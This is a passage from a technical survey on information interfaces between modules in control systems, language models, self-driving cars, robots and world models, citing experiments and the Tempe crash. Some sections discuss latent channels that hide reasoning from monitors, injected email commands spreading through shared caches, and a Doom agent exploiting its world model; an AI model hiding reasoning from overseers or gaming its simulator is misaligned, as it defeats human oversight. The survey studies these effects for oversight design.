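bits per step. Even a perfect channel leaves an error of $\sigma^2$. With $a=3$, staying within twice that minimum takes 2.1 bits, and staying within 10% of it takes 3.3. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) defines the same kind of curve for systems that aren't linear, which includes most robots. The information-theoretic function that researchers use to study it is only a lower bound on the required rate, as *Single-Letterization of Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Static Time-Invariant Control (STIC) Systems* (2026) notes. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) adds that,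 without linearity, holding a system near one point and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. The eigenvalue formula still applies near the point.

The theorem sets no minimum data rate for a four-wheeled warehouse robot, which rolls to a halt when messages stop. But if a robot balances on two wheels and its tilt triples every tenth of a second, the planner needs at least 16 bits per second about the tilt. The warehouse list carries nearly 2,000 bits per second but has no field for tilt, so the robot would fall over. Engineers could add a field, or they could give the motor controller its own tilt sensor so that the fastest-growing error never has to cross the interface.

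### A wider channel inside a language model

Nobody has a theorem like this for reasoning, so how much a narrow channel hurts performance there has to be measured by experiment. The clearest recent experiment compares two ways for a language model to pass its own results from one token to the next.

An ordinary model sends only the chosen token back to its first layer. The models in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) have a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so each token carries at most 16.6 bits. The final layer's latent vector, which an ordinary model discards, has 1,536 numbers, or nominally 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. The cache passes results only to higher layers, so to process a finished result further, the model has to write it out as text or calculate it again.

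The full-bandwidth transformer feeds the vector back along with the token. Two learned tables of weights, $W^H$ and $W^G$, combine the vector $h$ from the previous step with the token's own vector $e$ into the next input:

$$W^H h\odot\sigma(W^G e).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two rows number by number, so the token determines how much of each part of the vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token, and the model still writes ordinary text.

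Training is harder, because each input now depends on the previous output, and processing a long text one token at a time would be far too slow. Wang and colleagues trained the model in the ordinary way for the first 75% of the run. After that, the model read each text two or three times in parallel, each time with the vectors from the previous reading. Their largest runs used a model of 1 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens of text, and cost 1.28 or 1.5 times the usual computation. After further training to follow instructions, the more expensive model scored as follows, in percent:

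| Test | Standard model, 400 billion tokens | New model, feedback off | New model, feedback on | Standard model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming, three tries) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming, three tries) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

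The two middle columns give the most useful comparison, because the weights are the same and only the channel differs. Widening the channel nearly 1,500 times gained between 0.7 and 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues report that the new models match or approach standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. Since training also cost up to 1.5 times as much, the clearest saving is in data, which could still matter a lot to a developer running out of good text.

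The gain probably understates how much performance a model would lose with a fully narrow channel. With the feedback off, later steps could still read the cache, which is much wider than a token, so the experiment can't show how the model would perform if text were the only link between steps. Results at 1 billion parameters may also not carry over to much larger models, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Before the instruction training, the feedback did not consistently help on MATH-500.

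The wide channel gives the model no new information, since anyone with the weights could calculate the vectors from the text. Wang and colleagues did this for four solutions averaging 420 tokens. Three passes over the stored text reproduced the cached numbers to within about 1.2% and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. The channel saves computation and makes more of the information usable, because the vector holds results that the first layer couldn't work out from the token alone.

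The channel also lets the model leave more of its reasoning unwritten. Before instruction training, and without worked examples in the prompt, the model often wrote shorter solutions, as one would expect if some intermediate results had moved into the vectors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the chain of thought harder to monitor, and suggest tools that read the vectors directly. At this scale, a model that keeps the narrow channel scores a few points lower on tests of mathematics and programming.

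### Text or latent vectors between models

A system of several language models usually passes text from one to the next. The receiving model reads the text from the beginning and has to rebuild whatever understanding the sender had. Researchers have tried three kinds of latent message instead. *Beyond tokens* (2026) ranks them by how much they convey:

- Blends of token vectors convey the least, because they contain neither the sender's intermediate results nor what it has read.
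- Hidden states, which are latent vectors from inside the network, include intermediate results.
- The cache conveys the most, since it also lets the receiver look back at everything the sender read.

Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS both send the cache. According to *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), Cache-to-Cache converts the sender's cache with a learned mapping and merges it into the receiver's. In LatentMAS, the models build a shared working memory from what they have read and from reasoning they never put into words. *Agent Primitives* (2026) uses a simpler method. It joins one model's cache to the next model's instructions and renumbers the positions so that the receiver treats the whole as one text. This requires the models to have compatible caches, so the experiments use copies of the same model.

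*KVMARK* (2026), a study of how to detect tampering with such messages, reports that passing the cache has consistently beaten passing text on mathematics, common sense and programming, without extra training. It is summarizing experiments by other teams, most of which were promoting a latent method. An advantage for the cache is still plausible, because the receiver gets the computation the sender has already done on the text as well as the text's meaning.

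A cache is a much wider interface than text. If a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits a number, its cache holds about a million bits per token, some 60,000 times as many as the token itself. Newer methods send less. *KVMARK* describes one that keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions, and KITE, the method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication*, sends the cache of a single layer. For this model, the first would still send at least 6,000 times as many bits as text of the original length, and the second about 1,900 times as many. These methods make the cache easier to transmit, but they don't make the interface narrow in a way that would help an overseer.

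An engineer who moves from text to caches also loses the ability to restrict content. The cache covers everything the sender has read, so if that includes an email with a planted command, the receiver gets the command too. The engineer could not limit such a message to the integers and fixed choices that Jacob and colleagues use.

### Passing on only the rule

A system sometimes performs better when its modules exchange less information. Zhu (2026) tested this in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, using a method called Hourglass on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

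The usual method, Self-Refine, has a language model write a program, run it on the examples, look at the errors and revise the program. The model often ends up patching the program for each example separately, so that it fits the examples but fails on the test grid. Hourglass divides the work among separate calls to the same model, which share no conversation:

1. One call studies the examples and writes a schema for describing the grids, along with notes on each example.
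2. Another uses both to write the rule, after which the system deletes the notes.
3. A third turns the schema and rule into a program.
4. If the program gets an example wrong, a fourth revises the schema and rule and writes a new program from them.

GPT-5.5's single-run score rose from 51.9% with Self-Refine to 60.6% with Hourglass, and its best-of-five score rose from 62.8% to 76.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 8.0 and 9.8 points on the same two measures. In a test of writing hardware designs, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.1% with the standard method to 57.8% with Hourglass, but Self-Refine achieved half of that gain when given the same tidied-up specification.

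To find the cause, Zhu changed one part at a time on the grid puzzles:

| Version | GPT-5.5, one run | GPT-5.5, best of five | Gemini, one run | Gemini, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 51.9% | 62.8% | 54.4% | 76.9% |
| Self-Refine that also writes a schema and rule | 41.5% | 59.9% | 31.6% | 62.8% |
| Hourglass | 60.6% | 76.8% | 62.4% | 86.7% |
| Hourglass without the schema and rule during repairs | 58.1% | 74.7% | 72.8% | 79.9% |
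| Hourglass without rules about format | 58.6% | 76.4% | 73.6% | 89.0% |

Writing down a rule made Self-Refine worse. Performance improved only when the calls were separate, and most of the gain remained when the repairing call didn't see the rule, so Zhu attributes the gain to the isolation between stages. The quality of the first stages also matters. When a much weaker model wrote the initial schema, rule and program, GPT-5.5 could not make up for it in the repairs, and its single-run score fell to 40.1%.

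These results are weaker evidence for narrow interfaces than the name "Hourglass" suggests. Every call receives all the examples, and the schema and rule are free text of any length. Hourglass withholds old notes, discarded reasoning and earlier errors, but nothing about the puzzle. It also used about three times as many tokens as Self-Refine with GPT-5.5 and twice as many with Gemini, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. Zhu doubts that this explains most of the gain, but did not compare the methods with equal budgets.

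A perfect receiver could never do worse with a wider message, because it could ignore the extra part. So when narrowing helps, the reason must be the receiver's limits or how the modules learn. Language models are easily distracted by irrelevant text, and when shown a failed program they tend to patch it again. In Li and Shen's terms, narrowing can only increase the information gap, but it may reduce the accessibility and fitting gaps by more. Their figures show part of this effect. With two features, every possible message had appeared in the controller's training. With 16, the message was new to the controller in 19 of the 96 test situations, and the accessibility and fitting gaps together were larger (0.069 against 0.047). The wider message was still better overall, because it reduced the information gap by much more.

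### Whether a required format harms reasoning

A typed interface often forces a language model to answer in a fixed format, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the answer worse. Some worry that following the format uses capacity the model could have applied to the problem, or that a format with no room for intermediate steps removes the text the model needs to reason in. Others argue that a format does little harm if the model can reason before filling it in.

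Zhu's experiments give some support to both sides. Dropping the format rules from Hourglass made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, but it raised Gemini's score by 11 points with a single run and by only 2 with five runs. Zhu suggests that a strict form may lock in an early mistake, which matters less when the model gets several runs.

Requiring a certain kind of content did more harm. On puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, where the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated phrases, GPT-5.5 scored 58.3% on a single run when it answered directly. When it had to write out the rule and then apply it, the score fell to 25.0% with Self-Refine and 46.5% with Hourglass. Gemini lost almost nothing with Hourglass on a single run and gained 11.8 points with five runs. A model may be able to use a pattern that it can't fully state, like the person in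 Wei Dai's example who can translate French but can't explain how. Whatever the model fails to state doesn't reach the next stage.

Most typed messages require much less than a grammar. The restricted types of Jacob and colleagues caused no measurable loss in performance when the receiver needed only a score or a time slot. For harder questions, engineers can let the sender reason in free text, keep that text in the log, and pass on only the completed form. The interface is no wider than before, and the format affects only the last step. This won't help if the form has no field for something the receiver needs, such as the wording of a bug report.

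## Interfaces between perception and planning in cars and robots

In the classic self-driving car design, the perception module passes the planner a list of objects in a fixed format. Each entry gives the object's class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, and its position, size, speed and one or more predicted paths. The planner looks for a route that keeps clear of those paths.

Suppose the list has room for 100 objects at 1,000 bits each, which is enough for three predicted paths of ten points plus the other fields. At ten lists a second, it carries a million bits per second. Eight cameras with two million colour pixels each, at ten frames a second, produce nearly four billion bits per second, about 4,000 times as much. Most of what the list leaves out, such as the colour of shopfronts, doesn't matter for driving, but it may also leave out which way a pedestrian is looking, a wave from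 another driver, or the shine of ice on the road. Designers can add a field for each of these, but only if they think of it first.

### The crash in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the best-known failure of such a system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a lit, dry road in Tempe, Arizona. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact (a car at 40 miles an hour covers 100 metres in that time) and tracked her until the crash, but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

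The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the system first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the class several times. After each change, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Prediction depends on those positions. An object that has moved 1.4 metres to the left in the past second is probably walking, but it appears to be standing still if the software uses only its latest position. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

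Classifying Herzberg correctly might not have been enough either. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The list could include a pedestrian in the middle of the road, but the rules for predicting paths did not allow for one crossing there.

The problem was that the prediction software discarded an object's history whenever its class changed, and a slight change in the evidence can change the class. A wider class field would not have helped, since naming a class takes only a few bits. Perception could have sent a probability for every class, or the prediction software could have kept the recorded positions whatever the class. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

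The operator, whose job was to watch the road, also contributed to the crash by looking down towards her phone. The interface's fixed classes did help the investigators establish when the system detected Herzberg, how it classified her, and when it identified the danger. This would have been much harder with a record of latent vectors.

### A guard that checks the plan against the list

An explicit list also lets a second program check the planner. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a car whose perception system builds a model of the local road, with the positions and relevant attributes of other road users, pedestrians and obstructions. The planner proposes an action, and a separate guard in effect simulates the action against the model and blocks it if the result is unsafe. Engineers can write the guard as ordinary software and understand it completely,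 even if the planner is a neural network. They could not do this if perception sent only latent vectors, because the guard would have no explicit model to simulate the action against.

In a longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that critical systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish such a rate, so engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is currently impossible for trained networks, so they want to trust the networks as little as they can.

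The guard doesn't remove this trust, because a trained network still builds the model that the guard reads. In Tempe, a guard with the same list would probably have let the car drive on, since no predicted path crossed the car's lane. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this weakness and consider two ways to work around it.

A much simpler system with its own sensor, such as automatic emergency braking, can act as a guard. With a radar and a few equations about how cars move, it can detect an obstruction ahead without classifying it. Engineers can give strong assurance for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But such a guard brakes hard, sometimes without need, and may cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a third system between the planner and the emergency brake. In their example, the main system classifies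 an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The middle system classifies the object as possibly hazardous and makes the car change lanes before the emergency system detects an obstruction and brakes hard. The middle system also uses machine learning and may be wrong, but it only has to make emergency braking rarer. It helps most if its mistakes differ from those of the main system, though Bloomfield and Rushby concede that this benefit is hard to estimate in any particular case.

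The other way is to improve the model itself. Conventional perception infers objects from images. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the reverse, using the model to predict what the sensors should report next and correcting it when the prediction is wrong. A large error would trigger a slower process that reconsiders the scene. This would give the list a continuous check that the warehouse list lacks. They support the proposal with an analogy to human perception but offer no measurements, so it is more a promising research direction than a solution.

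### Lists and latent vectors side by side

A designer can give the planner both the list and latent vectors from perception, and give the guard only the list. Waymo has described a mixture of this kind for its driverless taxis, in which learned vectors pass between the components and the system also produces objects and road elements in a structured form that other software can check.

Giving the planner vectors as well as the list doesn't weaken the guard, which checks the proposed action and doesn't need to know how the planner chose it. If the vectors lead the planner to drive through a listed pedestrian, the guard will still reject the action. But the vectors can carry a lot of information that isn't in the list, so a technician who reads the list afterwards may not be able to explain what the car did. If the car slows down for no listed reason, the technician can't tell from the list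 whether the planner detected ice or reacted to a shadow.

The vectors may also make the planner less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, because it can learn to depend on image details that happened to accompany the right action in training. Robot researchers have tested this effect with and without such a path, in an experiment described below.

### Four ways to instruct a robot's controller

Many current robots divide the work by speed. A large model that handles images and language decides what to do a few times a second, and a smaller controller issues motor commands much more often. Researchers call the combination a vision-language-action model. Four kinds of interface between the two parts are in use:

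| Interface | Example | Message | Illustrative width | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text subtask | Hi Robot, π0.5 | "Pick up the plate" | About 70 bits | Yes |
| Target pose or drawn path | HAMSTER | Where the hand should go | 128 bits for a pose of eight numbers | Yes |
| Latent vector | Helix | One vector from inside the large model | 65,536 bits for 4,096 numbers | No |
| Internal features | GR00T, MolmoAct2 | Vectors for every piece of the image and text | 16 million bits for 500 vectors of 2,048 numbers | No |

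The widths are based on 17 bits per token and 16 bits per number. The sizes in the last two rows are round figures, not specifications.

In Helix, a system from the robot company Figure, a large model updates a latent vector seven to nine times a second while a controller acts 200 times a second, so each vector has to serve for more than 20 motor commands. The controller also receives its own camera images, so it can correct a movement between updates. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that without such input a target may be out of date before the robot reaches it. Figure trained the two parts jointly, so the vector has no fixed meaning.

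A system can also use several of these interfaces at once. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, writes a subtask in English before it acts, but its controller also attends directly to the large model's internal features, according to *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut* (Lin, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026). Because information can bypass the subtask, a technician who reads it sees only part of what the controller received.

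Even where text is the main channel, the controller may handle only a small part of what the channel allows. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a robot that can pick up cups and put them in containers but freezes when someone asks, "Can you clear the table so I can work here?" It succeeds when told, "Pick up the white mug and place it in the bin." Robot training data consist mostly of short commands like this one, which name an action, an object and a destination. The interface's declared type is free text, but the commands that work are closer to a record with three fields. If there were 16 actions, 32 objects and 32 destinations, 14 bits would cover every such command.

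Xu and Wu break a task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and measure how much of the task an instruction states. Putting a banana and an apple into a bowl is two events with six components. "Put the fruit away" gives both actions, identifies the objects only to someone who can see the table, and omits the destination. It covers four of the six components, only two of them explicitly, and combines the two events into one. In simulated tasks with π0.5 and two other models, the controllers did fairly well when they had to infer which object an instruction meant, but much worse when part of the task was missing or several events were compressed into one phrase. Complete instructions also worked better when the robot received them one event at a time. A slow model that passes on text therefore has to translate human requests into the narrow range of instructions the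 controller handles well, and makes little use of the extra freedom of English.

### Language against a plan of three numbers

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, compared language with a short numerical plan as ways of commanding the same controller. In their simulation, the command specifies which of two cubes a robot arm should lift. The plan is three numbers that identify the target cube by its position. A small network expands them into eight vectors of 2,048 numbers each and adds these to the controller's other inputs. At 16 bits per number, the vectors have room for 262,144 bits, but they are computed from the plan alone, so they carry at most 48 bits of information.

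The researchers trained three controllers, each with separate inputs for the different kinds of command, and switched on one input at a time. They report a steer range, which is the difference in outcome between opposite commands. It is zero if the command has no effect.

| Command | Steer range in three training runs | Cubes grasped |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical plan | +0.70, +0.48, +0.45 | 33% |
| Choice made by a separate model that reasons in language | −0.05, +0.03, +0.08 | 50% |
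| Instruction given to the controller as text | +0.13, +0.20, +0.20 | 13% |
| Sentence converted into the same eight vectors | 0.00, −0.08, 0.00 | 6% |

Cercola and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the first two rows, where the average steer range is 0.54 for the plan and 0.02 for language. The arm grasped more cubes under the language model than under the plan, so clumsiness does not explain its failure to follow the command. The plain text instruction represents language more fairly in one respect, because it had some effect, with an average of 0.18. But the arm then rarely grasped anything, and with the converted sentence it almost never did, so those rows are weak evidence of how well a competent controller could follow language.

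The difference comes from whether the controller had learned to use the message, not from the channel's width, so the experiment is mainly about training. Choosing between two cubes takes a single bit, which every one of these channels can carry. The last row uses the same eight vectors as the plan, with a slightly larger network to produce them. A controller trained on far more varied commands might follow English well, so the experiment doesn't show that English is a worse medium for plans in general.

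Another result matters more for oversight. When the researchers gave the controller opposite commands through the plan and through language, the plan determined the target in all 240 trials. Anyone who read only the English command would have been wrong about which cube the arm was going for. Similarly, a robot could produce a clear written plan while a separate latent vector determined its actions.

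The numerical plan can be both readable and effective, at least in this task. Cercola and colleagues also let the system learn its own plan by compressing 48 numbers that describe a demonstrated movement into two. The learned plan steered the arm about as well as the three-number position, which a technician could mark on the camera image.

### When the controller ignores the plan

A controller with its own view of the scene may not need the message at all. If the arm in every demonstration lifts the cube nearer to it, the controller can learn to choose that cube from the image and ignore the plan. Cercola and colleagues call such a plan redundant. They measure redundancy by training a small network to predict the decision $y$ from the controller's other inputs $c$:

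$$\widetilde R=1-\frac{H(y\mid c)}{\ln m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible decisions, assumed equally common, and $H(y\mid c)$ is the network's remaining uncertainty, measured in natural-logarithm units. With two options, a network that is always 90% sure has a remaining uncertainty of 0.325 out of a maximum of 0.693, so the redundancy is 0.53.

The researchers then changed only the demonstrations. In a set of simulated household tasks, π0.5 habitually chose one of two bowls, and demonstrations of this habit had a redundancy of 0.47. The researchers replaced them with pairs in which the same scene led to opposite choices, so the image no longer predicted the choice and redundancy fell to zero. The steer range rose from 0.19 to 0.65 in trials where the arm grasped something. The controller, the interface and the rest of the training recipe stayed the same in each of six pairs of training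 runs. This isolates the effect of training better than the comparison with language does, because neither the width nor the kind of message changed.

Adding the plan through the interface also lowered the rate of successful grasps by 27 percentage points, even with zero redundancy. Cercola and colleagues ran all the experiments in simulation, and none of the four effect sizes they had predicted matched the results. Their explanation predicts when a controller will use a plan, but not whether the robot will do better with one.

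A plan was most useful when the camera lost sight of the target. In another test, the researchers hid the target partway through the movement. A controller that kept its earlier plan had a success rate up to 36 percentage points higher than the original model's, and it beat one that made a new plan from each obscured image. Similarly, when a pallet has disappeared behind a shelf, the message gives the warehouse robot's planner information it can no longer get elsewhere.

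### Closing the direct path from the camera

Lin and colleagues tested the side path. A controller that learns from a limited set of demonstrations may pick up what they call vision-action shortcuts. For example, if the camera stayed in one place during training, the controller might use the edge of the table to determine where to move, and then miss when someone shifts the camera.

The training method has two stages. In the first, the controller receives no images. It learns to produce each demonstrated movement from the instruction, the robot's current position, and a target of eight numbers that describe where the hand and gripper end up. In the second, 100 latent vectors carry information from the images to the controller, which has no other visual input. Training minimises the usual error in the movement plus 0.3 times the error in reconstructing the eight-number target from these vectors.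 The target serves as a training label for what the vectors should convey, so the robot doesn't need it in use.

The method raised the success rates of four existing models by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points in simulation. The test used 10,030 variants of familiar tasks, with changes such as a moved camera, different lighting or rearranged objects. On three tasks with a real robot, the success rate rose from 53.3% to 70.0% under new lighting, from 30.0% to 46.7% with a changed camera set-up, and from 50.0% to 63.3% with distracting objects. Each real-robot figure comes from only 30 trials.

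To separate the causes, Lin and colleagues removed or added parts of the method in one of the models, MolmoAct2:

| Version | Success on familiar tasks | Success on changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.5% | 63.6% |
| Original model, also trained to reconstruct the target | 93.2% | 65.5% |
| Original model, with a first stage without images or target | 93.8% | 65.5% |
| 100 vectors as the only visual path, no special training | 93.5% | 65.7% |
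| Full method without the first stage | 93.7% | 68.2% |
| Full method without reconstructing the target | 93.5% | 68.9% |
| Full method with direct access to the images' features | 94.3% | 67.7% |
| Full method | 94.1% | 71.9% |

Closing the direct path in the original model gained about two points, and each of the two kinds of training gained a little under two when added alone. The full method gained 8.3, more than the three separate gains combined, so the restriction and the training seem to work better together. The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative for a mixed interface in a car. Opening a direct path to the features lowered the score by 4.2 points under changed conditions but made no real difference on familiar tasks, so an engineer who tested only in familiar conditions would see no reason to keep it closed.

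The results don't show that narrowness helps, because the interface isn't narrow. If each of the 100 vectors had 1,024 numbers, they would nominally hold 1.6 million bits per layer, compared with 128 for the target. Training requires the vectors to contain the target but doesn't penalise anything else they contain, so any remaining shortcuts could still pass through. Almudévar and colleagues found the same gap in concept bottleneck models. The pattern also varies with the kind of change. Under different lighting, the version that did not reconstruct the target succeeded more often than the full method (91.1% against 85.6%). Because each version had only one attempt per variant, small differences between rows may not mean much.

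### Copying an expert's internal vector

Engineers can also fix the receiving module first and train perception to fit it. Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) did this in *LCLA* for a small wheeled robot that drives to an object someone names, such as "the black chair". They first trained an expert network in simulation, using exact geometry. It takes in 159 numbers describing the robot's motion, the goal and nearby obstacles, passes them through internal layers of 512, 256 and 128 numbers, and outputs two wheel speeds. They then froze the expert and trained an adapter to predict the values of its 256-number layer from camera images and an instruction. The expert's remaining layers turn the adapter's output into wheel speeds.

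The experiment varied the adapter's design and its training target independently. The adapter either worked from one summary of the image and one of the text, or used the instruction to pick out relevant parts of the image. It was trained either to predict the expert's internal vector or to imitate the expert's wheel speeds. Training took place in Room A, while Room B had a new layout and some new kinds of object.

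| How the adapter reads the image | What it predicts | Success in Room A | Success in Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Wheel speeds | 49.0% | 19.4% |
| Guided by the instruction | Wheel speeds | 60.1% | 49.3% |
| Summary | Expert's vector | 62.5% | 57.6% |
| Guided by the instruction | Expert's vector | 90.4% | 80.5% |

Both changes helped in both rooms. In Room A, their combined effect was 16.8 points larger than the sum of their separate effects, which Subedi and colleagues take as evidence that the two reinforce each other. In Room B, however, it was 7 points smaller. It is safer to conclude that each change is worth making by itself. Part of the last row's advantage in Room A came from a larger adapter, since enlarging the adapter that used summaries raised its success from 62.5% to 71.8%. The ranking held on a real robot, where the full method succeeded in 70.7% of 82 trials, compared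 with 40.2% for the version that read the image the same way but imitated wheel speeds.

The two versions compared in the second column had about the same capacity, even though the expert's vector has 256 numbers and the wheel speeds only two. The instruction-guided network that imitated wheel speeds also had an internal layer of 256 numbers, followed by layers of the same sizes as the expert's, so the column does not compare a wide message with a narrow one. The versions differed in whether training specified what those 256 numbers should be and whether the layers after them stayed frozen.

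Subedi and colleagues tried other widths, and success in Room B was 47.0% with 128 numbers, 80.5% with 256 and 46.1% with 512. They conclude that matching the width of the expert's layer is critical. However, each width belongs to a different layer of the expert, so changing the width also moved the interface. With 512 numbers, the adapter has to reproduce an early stage of the expert's calculation, and with 128 it has to do nearly all of the calculation itself. The differences in success could therefore come from the interface's position, its width or both.

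The training objective mattered at least as much as the choice of interface. The full objective has three parts. The adapter's vector should be close to the expert's, it should resemble the expert's vector for the same moment more than those for other moments, and it should lead the frozen layers to choose the same wheel speeds. Training with only the first part gave 49.0% success in Room A, below the 60.1% from imitating the wheel speeds directly. Adding the second part gave 51.0%, adding the third instead gave 57.0%, and using all three gave 90.4%. A jump that large from one added term is surprising, and repeated training runs would make it more convincing.

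Freezing the receiver did not preserve the meaning of the messages either. Subedi and colleagues trained simple linear read-outs to recover the geometry of the scene from each kind of vector. The read-outs recovered the distance to the goal almost perfectly from the expert's vectors but almost nothing from the adapter's, although the frozen layers steered in the same direction for both in 84.3% of cases. An engineer who had learned to read the expert's vectors with these read-outs could not use the same method to check the finished robot's estimate of where the chair is.

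## Interfaces between a world model and a planner

A planner that tests candidate actions on a world model, as the warehouse planner does with its routes, can also use those tests to search for actions that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well.

### A small controller that reads the model's memory

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a system to drive a simulated car round randomly generated tracks. One network compresses each image into a code $z_t$ of 32 numbers. A second network predicts the next code from the current code, the action and its own memory, a hidden state $h_t$ of 256 numbers. The controller only weights these numbers and adds them up to get the steering, acceleration and braking:

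$$a_t=W_c[z_t\;h_t]+b_c.$$

The two networks of the world model have about 4.8 million parameters, and the controller has 867. Ha and Schmidhuber first trained the world model on 10,000 drives with random actions and no information about the score. They then trained the controller with an evolutionary search, which tries many variants and builds on the best. No error signal passed from the controller back into the world model, so the code could not adapt to the controller.

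| What the controller reads | Average score over 100 tracks |
|---|---|
| Code only | 632 ± 251 |
| Code only, with an extra layer in the controller | 788 ± 141 |
| Code and hidden state | 906 ± 21 |

A score of 900 counts as solving the task. At 16 bits a number, adding the hidden state widens the interface from 512 bits to 4,608. It also gives the controller information about earlier images and what is likely to come next. With this addition, the car stopped wobbling and missing sharp corners. But an extra layer in the controller gained 156 of the 274 points without widening the interface. More than half of the shortfall may therefore have come from how little the controller could do with the code, which Li and Shen would call an accessibility gap.

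### Playing the model instead of the game

In a second experiment, the controller learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom by practising entirely inside the world model, which now also predicted when the player would die. In early runs, the controller found a way to move that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as an agent playing the model instead of the game.

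Ha and Schmidhuber say the controller could exploit the world model because it had access to the model's hidden state. They compare this to letting a player see a game engine's internal memory, which makes it easier to find ways of manipulating the game. The same kind of access had raised the score in car racing, so the wider interface seems to have both improved the driving and given the controller a way to exploit the model.

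The evidence for the second effect is weaker, because the paper reports no Doom controller trained without the hidden state. A narrower interface might not have prevented the trick, because the controller would still influence the simulated monsters through its actions. A search that scores controllers inside the model will favour any action whose predicted result is better than the real one, whatever information the controller receives.

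Their remedy was to make the predictions more random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each one:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn and no need to exploit errors in the simulation. With more randomness, an exploit that depends on one exact prediction stops working, but too much randomness makes the simulated game too hard to learn from. In the real game, a player that moved at random survived 210 steps. The controller trained at the best temperature survived longer than the 750 steps that count as success, but results varied widely between trials, with a standard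 deviation of 556 steps.

### One latent space for both modules

More recent systems give the planner much wider access to the world model. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai et al., 2026) describes DWELL, which uses a single frozen network for images and text as both world model and planner, with a small set of added weights for each job. The modules share a state of 36 vectors with 2,048 numbers each, nominally 1.2 million bits. During real interaction, the world model updates this state from each new image. During practice, it predicts the next state from the action alone, and the planner acts on that prediction with no image or text in between.

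To find out whether sharing matters, Li and colleagues built a second version in which the world model keeps its own representation and a small trained adapter converts each prediction for the planner:

| Task | Success with a shared latent space | Success with an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing a box to a target) | 53% | 38% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) | 51% | 42% |
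| Navigation (moving through a simulated home) | 39% | 31% |

Each figure averages three training runs. In the first two tasks, the adapter version varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 14 and 10 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Li and colleagues don't give the adapter's width, so the result is little evidence about the effect of narrowness. It does suggest that converting one learned code into another itself lowers performance. Even with its wide shared state, DWELL was not the best method on every task. In navigation, a method that learned by trial and error, without a world model, did better, succeeding 73% of the time.

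DWELL also addresses one cause of the trouble in Doom. As a planner improves, it reaches situations that were absent from the world model's training, where predictions are least reliable. When Li and colleagues froze the world model after its first training, progress soon stopped in both puzzles. The full version continued to improve because it kept correcting the world model with new experience. However, DWELL predicts a single next state with no measure of uncertainty, so its planner can't distinguish predictions that are fairly certain from those that aren't.

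The shared state is a poor interface for an overseer. The overseer can read every action, but the world model computes each state from the previous one, so unread computation can run through 25 successive updates in a 25-move Sokoban game.

### Predicting from a few objects

A world model can also restrict what each prediction may depend on. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simple grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent represents an 8-by-8 grid as 64 vectors, one per cell. For each action the planner considers, a selector picks a small set of cells. One network predicts how these cells will change, and another component writes the changes back into the full state. Zhao designed that component so that it can't compute changes itself, because that would let predictions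 bypass the selection.

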